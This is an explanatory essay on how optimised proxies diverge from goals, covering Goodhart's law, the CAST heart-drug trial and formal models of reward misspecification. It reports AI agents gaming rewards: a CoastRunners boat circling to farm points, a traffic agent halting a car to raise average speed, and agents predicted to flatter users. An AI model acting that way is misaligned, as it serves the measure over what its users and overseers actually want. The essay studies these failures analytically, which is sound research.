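# How optimised measures diverge from intended goals in hard and unfamiliar problems

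## Goals, measures and optimisation

When people want a result that is hard to observe or describe, they often try to raise a number instead, such as a test score in place of learning. The number and the result usually improve together for a while, but if people push the number hard enough, it can keep rising while the result stalls or gets worse. Economists, social scientists and AI researchers have described this divergence, and one of the simplest examples is a boat race in a video game.

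In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, however, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent (a program that chooses actions) that researchers trained on this score, assuming that a high score would reflect finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The agent did not finish the race, but it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way.

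The *goal* is what the people setting a task want, whether or not they can write it down or measure it. Here they wanted a boat that races well. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of the goal, here the game's score. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process selects for high values of the proxy, for example by trying more candidates or training for longer. An *exploit* is a way of scoring high on the proxy without serving the goal, such as circling in the lagoon. An *honest solution* achieves the goal, not only a high score. The term describes the solution, and an exploit need not involve deception. *Proxy misalignment* is the condition in which raising the proxy no longer advances the goal, or works against it.

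In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) give these ideas a simple notation. Let *s* be one possible state of affairs, such as one complete run of the boat game. *G(s)* is how well that state serves the goal, and *M(s)* is its score on the proxy. The person in charge does not know *G* well enough to act on it, so they accept only states where *M(s)* is at least some threshold *c*. Raising *c* increases the optimisation pressure.

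In CoastRunners, a low threshold removes the runs in which the boat hardly moves and keeps plenty of good races, so selecting on the score helps. But once *c* exceeds the highest score a boat can reach while completing the course normally, the accepted set contains no normal races. The game still counts points the same way, but the selection now keeps different runs, and among these a high score is no longer a sign of good racing. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse, and they distinguish four mechanisms that can cause this.

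### Why people use numbers

People can seldom drop the proxy and aim directly at the goal, because in practice they need a number to make comparisons and to delegate work. An official responsible for a thousand schools cannot visit them all, but can rank them by exam results. A school district that hires outside tutors cannot sit in on every lesson, but it can write a contract that pays them for gains in test scores. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, mentions both uses, measuring systems and motivating behaviour, before discussing the damage that careless metrics do.

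Machine learning adds a further reason, because automatic training cannot run without a number. In *reinforcement learning* an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and acts again. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule that says what it does in each situation, so that behaviour followed by a high reward becomes more likely. The agent makes far too many attempts for a person to judge each one. Anything the designers wanted but left out of the reward has no effect on which behaviour the algorithm strengthens. OpenAI wrote that designers who cannot capture exactly what they want frequently end up with "imperfect but easily measured proxies", and that this often works well.

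A program can easily check whether a boat has crossed the finish line, but an untrained agent steers more or less at random. It may never finish, and so never receive a reward to learn from. Designers therefore often reward steps along the way, a technique called reward shaping. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, explains that the extra reward from the CoastRunners targets makes learning easier but can also change which policy is best. In this game, the best policy became going in circles, because the targets gave rewards again on every lap. Designers can avoid this problem by rewarding the change in a measure of progress, so that a boat gains nothing overall by returning to where it started.

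Many tasks have no equivalent of a game score, so developers have to build something to supply the reward. One option is a *reward model*, which is trained on people's ratings of a sample of outputs to predict how they would rate others. It then scores a much larger number of outputs that nobody reads. This puts two approximations between the reward and the goal, because the model imperfectly predicts ratings that are themselves an imperfect measure of quality.

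Another option is a *verifier*, a program or person that checks whether an answer meets stated conditions. Examples include a program that runs tests on new software and one that checks each step of a mathematical proof. A verifier can be completely reliable about the conditions it checks, but it gives no information about anything else.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI systems. Even if it supplies no reward during training, it exerts optimisation pressure when developers try several versions of a system and keep the one that scores best. OpenAI used the CoastRunners score both as a training reward and as part of an internal benchmark for racing games. Someone who read only the benchmark figures would have concluded that the agent raced better than people do.

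When an AI system uses exploits, either in training or when someone gives it a task, researchers speak of *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The general observation is much older than the boat race and is usually named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who joined the Bank of England in 1968. His version came from a particular failure, which he recounts in *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997). The Bank had asked him to find out whether an equation containing incomes and interest rates could forecast the demand for money in Britain, meaning how much money people and firms would hold. In 1970 he and his colleagues reported that the relationship looked quite stable. If so, the authorities could steer the quantity of money by moving interest rates, without the direct limits on bank lending that Britain had kept more or less continuously since 1939.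 The Bank used the finding as one argument for lifting those limits, and a new system replaced them in 1971.

In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and broad money (which includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster than the equation predicted, although interest rates had reached 13 per cent by the autumn of 1973. The equation had broken down within a couple of years of being estimated. Goodhart argues that the reform changed how banks behaved. They were now free to compete, and offered such high rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money with a bank. Broad money grew for reasons that had played little part in the earlier data. His critics blamed loose monetary policy instead.

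Goodhart described the experience in a footnote, which he later called jocular, for a conference in Australia in 1975. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) quotes the original wording, in which "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". (Goodhart's later version refers to a government relying on the regularity and omits "tend to".) He had noticed that such equations failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In Britain, the equation for narrow money, which the Bank had not preferred, stayed stable. This pattern is better evidence than the British breakdown alone, because a general economic upheaval would not obviously affect the preferred indicator most,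 but it is still one economist's impression of three turbulent years.

Steele explains the logic with wedding rings. Sales of rings in April may well predict weddings in June. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying. The correlation held only under the customs and policies in force when the data were collected, and the new policy changed them.

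Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar idea independently. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) offers "pessimistic laws". The more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more subject it will be "to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He admits that his evidence is mostly anecdotal. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in a test taught them the answers to some of its questions. Some police departments faced pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more old burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Soviet factories judged by the weight of their output made the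 largest nails, and those judged by the number of items made the smallest.

Campbell says that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that they lose this value when the scores become the goal of the teaching. He also compares Chicago's vote count with its census. Elaborate precautions protected the vote count and very few protected the census, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right to. Votes decided jobs, money and power, while politicians had made little use of the census until shortly before he wrote, so nobody had much reason to falsify it.

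The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" when it becomes a target. *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) discusses the audit of British universities, a growing set of procedures by which outsiders rated their teaching, research and administration. Strathern took the idea from Keith Hoskin, a writer on accounting, and McIntyre (2000) describes her wording as a more succinct and more general restatement of the law.

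Goodhart described a relationship between quantities, which can break down without anyone cheating. The banks of 1972 were doing what the new rules invited them to do. Campbell described how people behave when they have a stake in an indicator. He argued that the more an indicator is used to make decisions, the more prone it is to corruption and the more likely it is to damage the activity being measured, such as teaching or policing. Goodhart's statement does not cover that damage. Strathern made a more general claim than either, leaving out the setting, the mechanism and the degree. She wrote that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

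Taken literally, that is too strong. Campbell notes that the American cost-of-living index seemed "relatively immune to distortion", even though it was regularly used in political decisions. Many writers now use *Goodhart's law* to mean that a measure *tends* to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target, which keeps Strathern's generality and Goodhart's caution. The boat race is an example of Goodhart's law in this sense but not of Campbell's law, since nobody tampered with the score.

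### The argument in three premises

Knowing that optimised measures tend to diverge from goals, with exceptions, is of limited use when deciding whether to trust a specific number. The argument for expecting divergence on hard and unfamiliar problems in particular rests on three premises.

1. Measures are imperfect. For most goals, any proxy that people can actually compute leaves something out, so some ways of scoring high do not serve the goal.
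2. Routes are unforeseen. When a problem is hard or new, the people who choose the proxy cannot list in advance the ways in which a solver might raise it, and so cannot check which of those ways serve the goal.
3. Optimisation finds the gap. A process that selects strongly for high values of the proxy will tend to arrive at exploits wherever they score higher than honest solutions or are easier to reach.

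When people strongly optimise a proxy on a hard or unfamiliar problem, the proxy tends to rise without a matching rise in the goal, often in a way nobody planned for.

Someone could reject the conclusion by disputing any of its three premises. If a proxy captured the goal completely, surprising ways to score highly would be welcome, because they would also achieve the goal. If designers could foresee the ways to score highly, they could block the bad ones before training. If optimisation pressure stayed weak, an imperfect proxy might still work well, as the CoastRunners score does for distinguishing boats that race from boats that drift.

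The boat race supports the first and third premises well but the second only in part. The researchers did not foresee the exploit in the lagoon, but steering a boat around a course is neither a hard problem nor a new one, and anyone watching could see at once that the agent was not racing. The example therefore cannot show whether difficulty makes exploits more common or only harder to notice. If difficulty did neither, there would be no reason to trust measures less on hard problems than on easy ones.

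## Why a number leaves out part of the goal

The first premise, that measures are imperfect, applies to easy problems as much as hard ones, so it can stand or fall whatever difficulty turns out to do. A proxy would be perfect if it ranked every possible state of affairs in the same order as the goal, so that a higher *M(s)* always came with a higher *G(s)*. One pair of states in the wrong order is enough to make it imperfect. Put that way, the premise is close to trivial, since hardly any real measure would pass. It is more useful to ask what a measure leaves out, and whether raising the number makes the missing part worse. (Random error, such as luck on the day of an exam, is a separate problem that arises even when a measure leaves nothing out.)

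### Kinds of gap

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, deliberately created gaps between proxies and goals. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies across four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They also wrote each goal as a formula, which the agents never received, so they could compare an agent's score on the proxy with its score on the goal. They sort the flaws into three classes.

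A *misweighting* error occurs when the proxy includes the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. In the traffic simulation, the goal combined short journeys with gentle acceleration, which keeps carbon emissions down. If the proxy penalises acceleration too lightly, optimising it will add a lot of emissions to make journeys slightly faster.

In an *ontological* error, the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea. Congestion could mean long journeys or low average speed, and the two sound interchangeable. When Pan and colleagues rewarded average speed, agents with small neural networks merged their car onto the highway as intended, but agents with larger networks stopped it on the slip road. Average speed rose because the cars already on the highway, which far outnumbered the stopped car, no longer had to slow down for it. Average journey time also rose,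 because the stopped car made no progress.

A *scope* error occurs when the proxy covers too few places, times or cases. For example, if a city monitors speeds only on its highways because monitoring every road would cost too much, it can improve the figures by pushing congestion onto local streets.

Pan and colleagues class the omission of part of a goal as ontological. In their COVID-19 simulation, the goal balanced public health, the economy and the political cost of restrictions, but one proxy ignored the political cost. The agent with the larger network imposed restrictions before hospitals showed signs of trouble. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but a real public might not have tolerated the early restrictions. Omission could also count as misweighting with a weight of zero, so the classes are not sharply separated.

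A measure can also include something that isn't part of the goal, especially when a program learns the measure from people's ratings. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models such a reward as a mixture, *r = αq + (1 − α)s*. Here *q* is how acceptable an answer really is, *s* is a feature that raters happened to favour, and *α*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the reward that reflects real quality. If *α* is 0.5, a blunt, correct answer with *q* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.5, while a flattering, mistaken one with *q* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.9 gets 0.65, so training on this reward would favour the mistaken answer.

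In five of the nine cases that Pan and colleagues built, enlarging the networks led to worse results on the intended goal. This happened with one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four with ontological errors and the only one with a scope error. Nine hand-made cases cannot show how often each kind of flaw does harm in practice. Whether a proxy does harm also depends on how it is optimised. One misweighted proxy in Riverraid did no damage as the networks grew, but with longer training, the proxy and true rewards both improved at first and then the true reward fell.

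Whether a measure is incomplete depends on whose goal it is compared with, as the insulin case shows. The proxy was the patient's medical risk, which the agents with larger networks reduced by giving more insulin. At the prices the researchers used (32 cents a unit, and $1,350 for an emergency visit), the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they took the goal to be low expected cost, as it might be for a patient with little money. A patient who could easily afford the insulin might see no gap between the measure and the goal.

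Sometimes nobody can measure the missing part. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, describes AI systems that propose ideas, run experiments and interpret the results. Akhbari defines the true quality of their output along one or more dimensions, such as correctness, novelty and cost, and says that in practice nobody can compute it. The systems therefore optimise a proxy, and it is hard to tell how far that proxy is from true quality. The gap is easier to see in a famous case from medicine, where somebody eventually did measure the missing part.

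### The heart-drug trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and leave it prone to extra beats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. People who had many extra beats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and by the 1980s several drugs could suppress the beats. Doctors wanted their patients to survive, and they used the number of extra beats as a proxy for that goal.

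The proxy could be studied in a much smaller trial than the goal. In a 2015 article for the James Lind Library, the cardiologist John Hampton recalls planning a trial of one such drug, lorcainide, in 1980. His team thought about 100 patients would be enough to detect a 25 per cent fall in serious arrhythmias (disturbances of the heart's rhythm), but did not expect so small a trial to reveal any effect on deaths. Serious arrhythmias did become less frequent, but 9 of the 48 patients on lorcainide died, against 1 of the 47 on a placebo. The team put this down to chance, since they had not set out to study deaths and saw no pattern in the causes. Several journals rejected the paper, and it did not appear until 1993. Hampton came to think the drug had probably caused the deaths, although the trial was too small to settle it.

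Some experts had doubts about the measure from the start. In *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, Leefmann (2021) summarises a history by Bennett Holman and assumes it is correct. In this account, the US Food and Drug Administration and the drug companies held a conference on what evidence the companies would need for approval. Experts disagreed over whether to require proof that a drug prevented deaths or accept proof that it suppressed extra beats. Even the cardiologist Bernard Lown, who promoted the idea that extra beats could set off sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment for them. But most of the speakers took the industry's side, and the conference favoured the suppression of extra beats, which was the cheaper measure. The agency accepted it.

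The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, finally compared the proxy with the goal. Its patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. The investigators first gave them one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, to find one that suppressed the extra beats. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), this succeeded in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients (75 per cent). Only these patients entered the main trial, where the investigators randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo, so the proxy had already improved in everyone whose survival they compared.

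Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7 per cent), against 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0 per cent). This is roughly one extra death for every 20 people treated. The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. Doctors had prescribed them to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, but 33 patients in the drug group died from arrhythmia or had a non-fatal cardiac arrest, against 9 in the placebo group.

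These figures surprised the trial's safety monitoring board in April 1989, and the investigators stopped both drugs. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other at the time. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on a placebo (Journal Watch, 1991). The investigators continued with moricizine alone in a second trial, but they stopped that early too because too many patients died in their first two weeks on the drug and there was little chance of showing any long-term benefit (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992).

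Hampton's explanation is that the drugs probably caused arrhythmias of their own. A count of extra beats gives little information about a rare, fatal disturbance. Extra beats did predict death, but suppressing them with a drug did not remove the danger. In Pan and colleagues' terms, this was an ontological error. The optimisation pressure was considerable, since companies developed drugs to suppress extra beats, regulators approved them for doing so, and the trial's own first phase chose each patient's drug by the same standard.

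The measure was also a poor guide to which drugs helped patients. Beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, improved survival after a heart attack, and Maloney notes that this was apparently unrelated to any suppression of extra beats. Hampton's team had studied beta blockers before lorcainide but lost interest when they found little or no effect on arrhythmias. Anyone choosing drugs by how well they suppressed extra beats would have rejected beta blockers in favour of drugs that killed patients.

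A longer QT interval (a timing that doctors read from the heart's electrical trace) is a similarly misleading warning sign. The drug amiodarone often lengthens it but rarely causes dangerous heart rhythms. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages for Safety Pharmacology?* argues that modern screening rules might have kept amiodarone off the market if doctors had not already been using it.

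CAST is strong evidence about the patients in it, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. Claims about a national death toll are weaker. The popular book *Deadly Medicine* alleged that the new drugs had killed as many people as a war. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, compared drug sales with American death rates from coronary disease and found that the rates fell steadily throughout. Their data ruled out an excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year. Doctors also made a scope error in applying the trial's warning. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 reassessment, accepts the warning for patients like those in the trial but objects that doctors extended it to quite different heart conditions without direct data.

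### A model of limited resources

In CAST, one drug had two effects, and the measure captured only one of them. More generally, the unmeasured part of a goal might suffer because it often competes with the measured part for the same time, money or attention. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a mathematical model of this.

The model describes a world by *L* attributes, all of which people care about. The goal goes up whenever any attribute goes up. The proxy depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and goes up whenever any of those does. Resources are limited, so only some combinations of attributes are possible, and each attribute has a lowest level it can reach. A machine then changes the world step by step, passing only through possible states, and eventually raises the proxy as high as it can go. The model assumes nothing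 else about how the machine works. In particular, the machine gives no weight to the attributes that the proxy omits.

Suppose a school has 12 teaching hours a week to divide among reading, arithmetic and music. The benefit from each subject is the square root of its hours, so each extra hour helps less than the one before. The goal is the sum of all three square roots (*L* = 3), and the proxy is a test that covers only reading and arithmetic (*J* = 2).

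| Hours (reading / arithmetic / music) | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 / 4 / 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.5 / 4.5 / 3 | 4.24 | 5.97 |
| 5 / 5 / 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 5.5 / 5.5 / 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 6 / 6 / 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

An even split is best for the goal. Each hour moved out of music raises the test score, so a school that cares only about the score moves all four. Moving the first hour lowers the goal's value by only 0.03, because music still has plenty of hours and the time is fairly useful in the other subjects. Moving the last hour lowers it by 0.79. Someone who tried a small shift towards the tested subjects and saw no harm would therefore learn very little about the effect of a complete shift.

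Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem shows that if the machine settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level, as music does here. They point out that this need not be a disaster. It isn't one in the school, because music can't fall below zero hours and so the goal never drops below 4.90.

Their second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited damage. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or bad. Second, at least one of the omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough. If both hold, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push the goal below any given level, whichever attributes the designer includes and whatever method the machine uses. The second condition is easy to overlook when quoting the result, but it matters because neglecting a music class does limited damage,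 while neglecting a safety system at a chemical plant could do far more.

The paper's example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The goal is their sum, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The best outcome is 5 on each attribute, for a total of 20. Maximising the proxy gives about 7.07 on each of the two measured attributes and zero on the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

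In the example, the system starts out with high diversity and well-being, so improving revenue and engagement helps at first. The value of the goal rises, levels off and then falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that every other choice of two attributes for the proxy also ended in a loss.

### Employees and AI agents

Economists had already studied this problem in people rather than machines. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved that employees with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. A year later George Baker showed that incentive contracts distort behaviour when the performance measure doesn't fully match the employer's objective. Effort is limited, so a teacher who has the same 12 hours as the school in the example, and whose pay depends on test results, has the same reason to take time from music.

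Most teachers would not drop music, though, because they care about their pupils as well as their pay. The machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no such second motive. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts the economists' model to AI agents and allows for a second motive. Quality has *N* dimensions and the evaluation covers *K* of them, with *K* smaller than *N*. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among the dimensions, with diminishing returns on each. A number *λ*, between 0 and 1, describes how far the agent's behaviour is driven by the evaluation rather than by the designer's real goal, which training may have partly instilled.

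If dimension *i* has true importance *wᵢ* and weight *rᵢ* in the evaluation, the agent behaves as if its importance were *λrᵢ* + (1 − *λ*)*wᵢ*. When the evaluation does not cover a dimension, *rᵢ* is zero, which leaves only (1 − *λ*)*wᵢ*. Uncovered dimensions therefore always lose the largest share of their true importance.

Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into a dimension the evaluation doesn't cover than the best allocation would, and that it puts in strictly less under further assumptions about the returns to effort. The overall result then falls short of the best possible one. They call this an equilibrium because the agent is already doing the best it can given the weights it acts on. Fixing one symptom doesn't remove the cause while the evaluation still has a gap and the agent still responds to it.

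The school example, with every true weight and every test weight set to 1, shows how much the loss depends on *λ*. When *λ* is 0.5, reading and arithmetic keep their full weight, music has half, and the three subjects get 5.33, 5.33 and 1.33 hours a week. The goal is then 5.77, only 4 per cent below the maximum of 6. When *λ* is 0.9, music gets less than four minutes a week and the goal drops to 5.13. When *λ* is 1, which matches a machine that gives the goal no weight, the loss is 18 per cent. The theorem proves that there will be a loss, but it may be very small.

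It also measures that loss against the best possible allocation, not against the earlier situation. An agent can therefore fall short in Wang and Huang's sense and still leave everyone much better off than without it. They call any such shortfall reward hacking, so the term covers a slightly neglected music class as well as a boat going round in circles.

The same example suggests why misweighting might do less harm than omission. If a school cared only about a test that counted music at half its true value, it would also end up with 5.33, 5.33 and 1.33 hours. It would lose 4 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if the test left music out. This fits the pattern in the nine cases from Pan and colleagues, though there are too few cases to confirm it.

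A developer can examine an AI agent's reward model directly and calculate its weights, whereas an employer rarely knows exactly how a performance measure responds to each thing an employee does. This difference could help designers predict before release where the distortion will be. Wang and Huang propose doing this by dividing the weight the agent acts on by the true weight for every dimension. For example, if raters struggle to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing but wrong one, the reward model will give user satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy, and the developer can predict that the agent will flatter users.

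Wang and Huang treat a ratio above 1 as a sign of too much effort, but how the ratios compare across dimensions matters more. With *λ* at 0.5, reading and arithmetic have a ratio of exactly 1 and still get too many hours, because music's ratio is 0.5. The method also needs someone to list the dimensions and estimate their true weights, so it misses any dimension that nobody has thought of. Wang and Huang leave experimental tests of their predictions to future work.

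Their most worrying result concerns agents that use many tools, such as web search, a code editor and email. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality (whether the agent used it correctly), and so does each pair of tools that interact (whether the agent passed the right output from one to the other). If every pair interacts, there are at least 10 + 45 = 55 dimensions with 10 tools, and at least 5,050 with 100. If developers run five checks per tool, they would cover 50 of the 55 dimensions with 10 tools, but only 500 of the 5,050 with 100. As tools are added, coverage falls towards zero unless the number of checks grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

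Developers could judge the finished work as a whole instead of checking each interaction. Wang and Huang object that a single overall score provides only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator is. This objection is too strong, because the goal in their own model is itself a single number that depends on all the dimensions, and an evaluation that matched it would cause no distortion. The gap between score and goal comes from what the score fails to respond to, and a single score can respond to many things. For example, an evaluator who looks only at the final result can notice that the email reached the wrong person without having listed that failure in advance. The objection is more convincing when the finished work hides the fault, because overall judgement then fails.

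### When an incomplete measure is good enough

Plenty of incomplete measures work. In four of the nine cases from Pan and colleagues, the flawed proxy did no harm as the networks grew. One of these was a deliberately odd reward in Riverraid, which told a plane to survive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, although the real aim was the game's score. Agents with larger networks shot less but flew better and survived much longer, and they scored well because the game gives points for passing checkpoints. (Some agents did find a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.)

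A strong correlation between proxy and goal is reassuring, but it does not guarantee that the proxy is safe to optimise. Pan and colleagues found no reward hacking in the most strongly correlated pairs, but they did find it in some pairs with a clear positive correlation. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) prove in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that a correlated proxy can guarantee an improvement, provided that the trained policy stays close enough to the behaviour on which the correlation was calculated. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that simplifying a reward by leaving out terms does not usually make it safe to optimise.

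Relaxing the assumptions of the models of limited resources one at a time shows more precisely when an incomplete measure is safe. The first assumption is scarcity. Suppose the school is using only 8 of its 12 hours, with 2 each for reading and arithmetic and 4 for music. It can give the spare hours to the tested subjects and leave music alone. The proxy and the goal then both rise by 1.17. More generally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine holds every omitted attribute constant, a suitably designed proxy rises by exactly as much as the goal. In practice, it is hard to hold constant a long list of things that nobody has written down.

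The harm also depends on substitution, meaning that producing more of the measured attributes leaves less of the others. It is smaller when the same activity improves both. Suppose that every hour of reading or arithmetic also does as much for music as a quarter of an hour of music lessons. If the school now moves all 12 hours to the tested subjects, the goal's value is 6.63, compared with 6.45 for the even split. Wang and Huang accept that such links between dimensions weaken their result, but say that some under-investment remains as long as the links are imperfect. That is true here as well, but the best possible timetable is better than the fully test-driven one by just 0.002, which is too little to justify reforming a school.

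The starting point matters too. If the school begins with all 12 hours in music, the goal is at 3.46, and maximising test scores raises it to 4.90. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove something similar for small changes from the starting point. If the proxy contains the attributes where improvement is currently worth most, and the machine doesn't waste resources, then raising the proxy also raises the goal. This probably explains why so many measures look excellent when they are new. People tend to start measuring what they have been neglecting, and for a while the number and the goal rise together.

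Scarcity is only one reason why improving a number can damage the rest of the goal. In CAST, no resources were diverted from survival to the suppression of extra beats. Patients died because the drugs that suppressed the beats had another effect, which the measure did not include. More broadly, the damage occurs when the actions that improve the number also make something unmeasured worse, by using up what it needs or by harming it directly. Designers can look for such effects in the methods they expect a solver to use, but they may still miss them. Most of the experts who approved the heart drugs missed the harmful effect, even though they knew exactly which method they were approving.

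## How selecting for high scores selects for error

The heart drugs did harm that the count of extra beats did not measure. A high score can also mislead because part of it may be luck. Suppose a company tests 1,000 applicants and hires the one with the highest mark. That applicant is probably able, but probably also had a good day, since anyone equally able who had a bad day scored lower. Choosing the highest mark therefore selects for error as well as ability. How much this matters depends on how often very large errors occur and which candidates have them.

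### When large errors are rare

In the simplest model, a score is *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal value and *ξ* is the error. Suppose *G* and *ξ* each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose they are also independent, so a candidate's goal value doesn't help predict its error. About one candidate in 430 then scores 4 or more. A candidate that scores exactly 4 has an expected goal value of 2, because goal and error contribute equally on average.

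Selecting for high scores still helps in this model, because a higher score always goes with a higher expected goal value, but that value is smaller than the high score itself. A score of 2 goes with an expected goal value of 1, and a score of 6 with 3. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general formula. When the goal and the error both average zero, the expected goal value is the score multiplied by Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*ξ*)), where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The gap is wider when the measure is noisier. If the error had a variance of 3 instead of 1, a score of 4 would go with an expected goal value of only 1.

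Normally distributed errors never come to dominate high scores, because very large errors are so rare. A candidate could score 10 with a goal value of 5 and an error of 5, or with a goal value of 0 and an error of 10. The first combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the second.

The score does become less informative among the top scorers. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the correlation between goal and score within that group. If errors are normally distributed, this correlation shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If the overall correlation is 0.97, the score remains a useful guide until selection is stricter than about the top one in 3,000. Beyond that point the candidates are all very good, but their scores are little help in identifying the best one.

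### When large errors are fairly common

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are an example. The table compares the normal error with a heavy-tailed one (Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled). Both errors have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and are independent of the goal, which is normally distributed in each case.

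| Score | Expected goal with normal error | Expected goal with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.42 |

Up to a score of about 3, the heavy-tailed measure is at least as good as the one with normal errors, because most of its errors are smaller. Above that, higher scores on the heavy-tailed measure tend to indicate worse candidates. About one candidate in 4,500 scores above 10 with heavy-tailed errors, against roughly one in a trillion with normal errors, and nearly all of those candidates score that high because of a huge error, not their quality. The overall correlation between score and goal doesn't reveal this difference, since it is 0.71 in both columns.

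Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this pattern is general. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the expected value of the goal among the selected candidates returns to the average of all candidates. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the selected candidates are on average no worse than a random draw.

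El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through several combinations of goal and error, again assuming the two are independent. In three of them the goal has an upper limit, as when no candidate can be better than perfect. If the error follows an exponential distribution, the expected goal rises with the threshold and then levels off. If it follows a power law, which has a heavier tail, the expected goal rises, then drops sharply and returns to the average. With a log-normal error, their numerical calculations suggest that the expected goal rises, falls and then rises again, though they could not prove this. When goal and error both follow power laws, the measure becomes an excellent guide to the goal at the extremes if the error has the lighter tail, but becomes misleading if the error's tail is much heavier.

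El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from the exponential and power-law cases with an upper limit. A measure that has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal is safe only for selecting roughly the top half or more, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. This is too pessimistic as general advice. With normal errors there is no such limit, and in their own example with two power laws, the problem arises only when selecting a smaller group than about the top one in four million.

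Heavy tails also undermine a common safeguard. When developers train a language model on the scores of a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty depends on the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the trained model's output probabilities differ from the original's. Developers hope that a model that stays close to the original will not exploit the reward model's worst errors.

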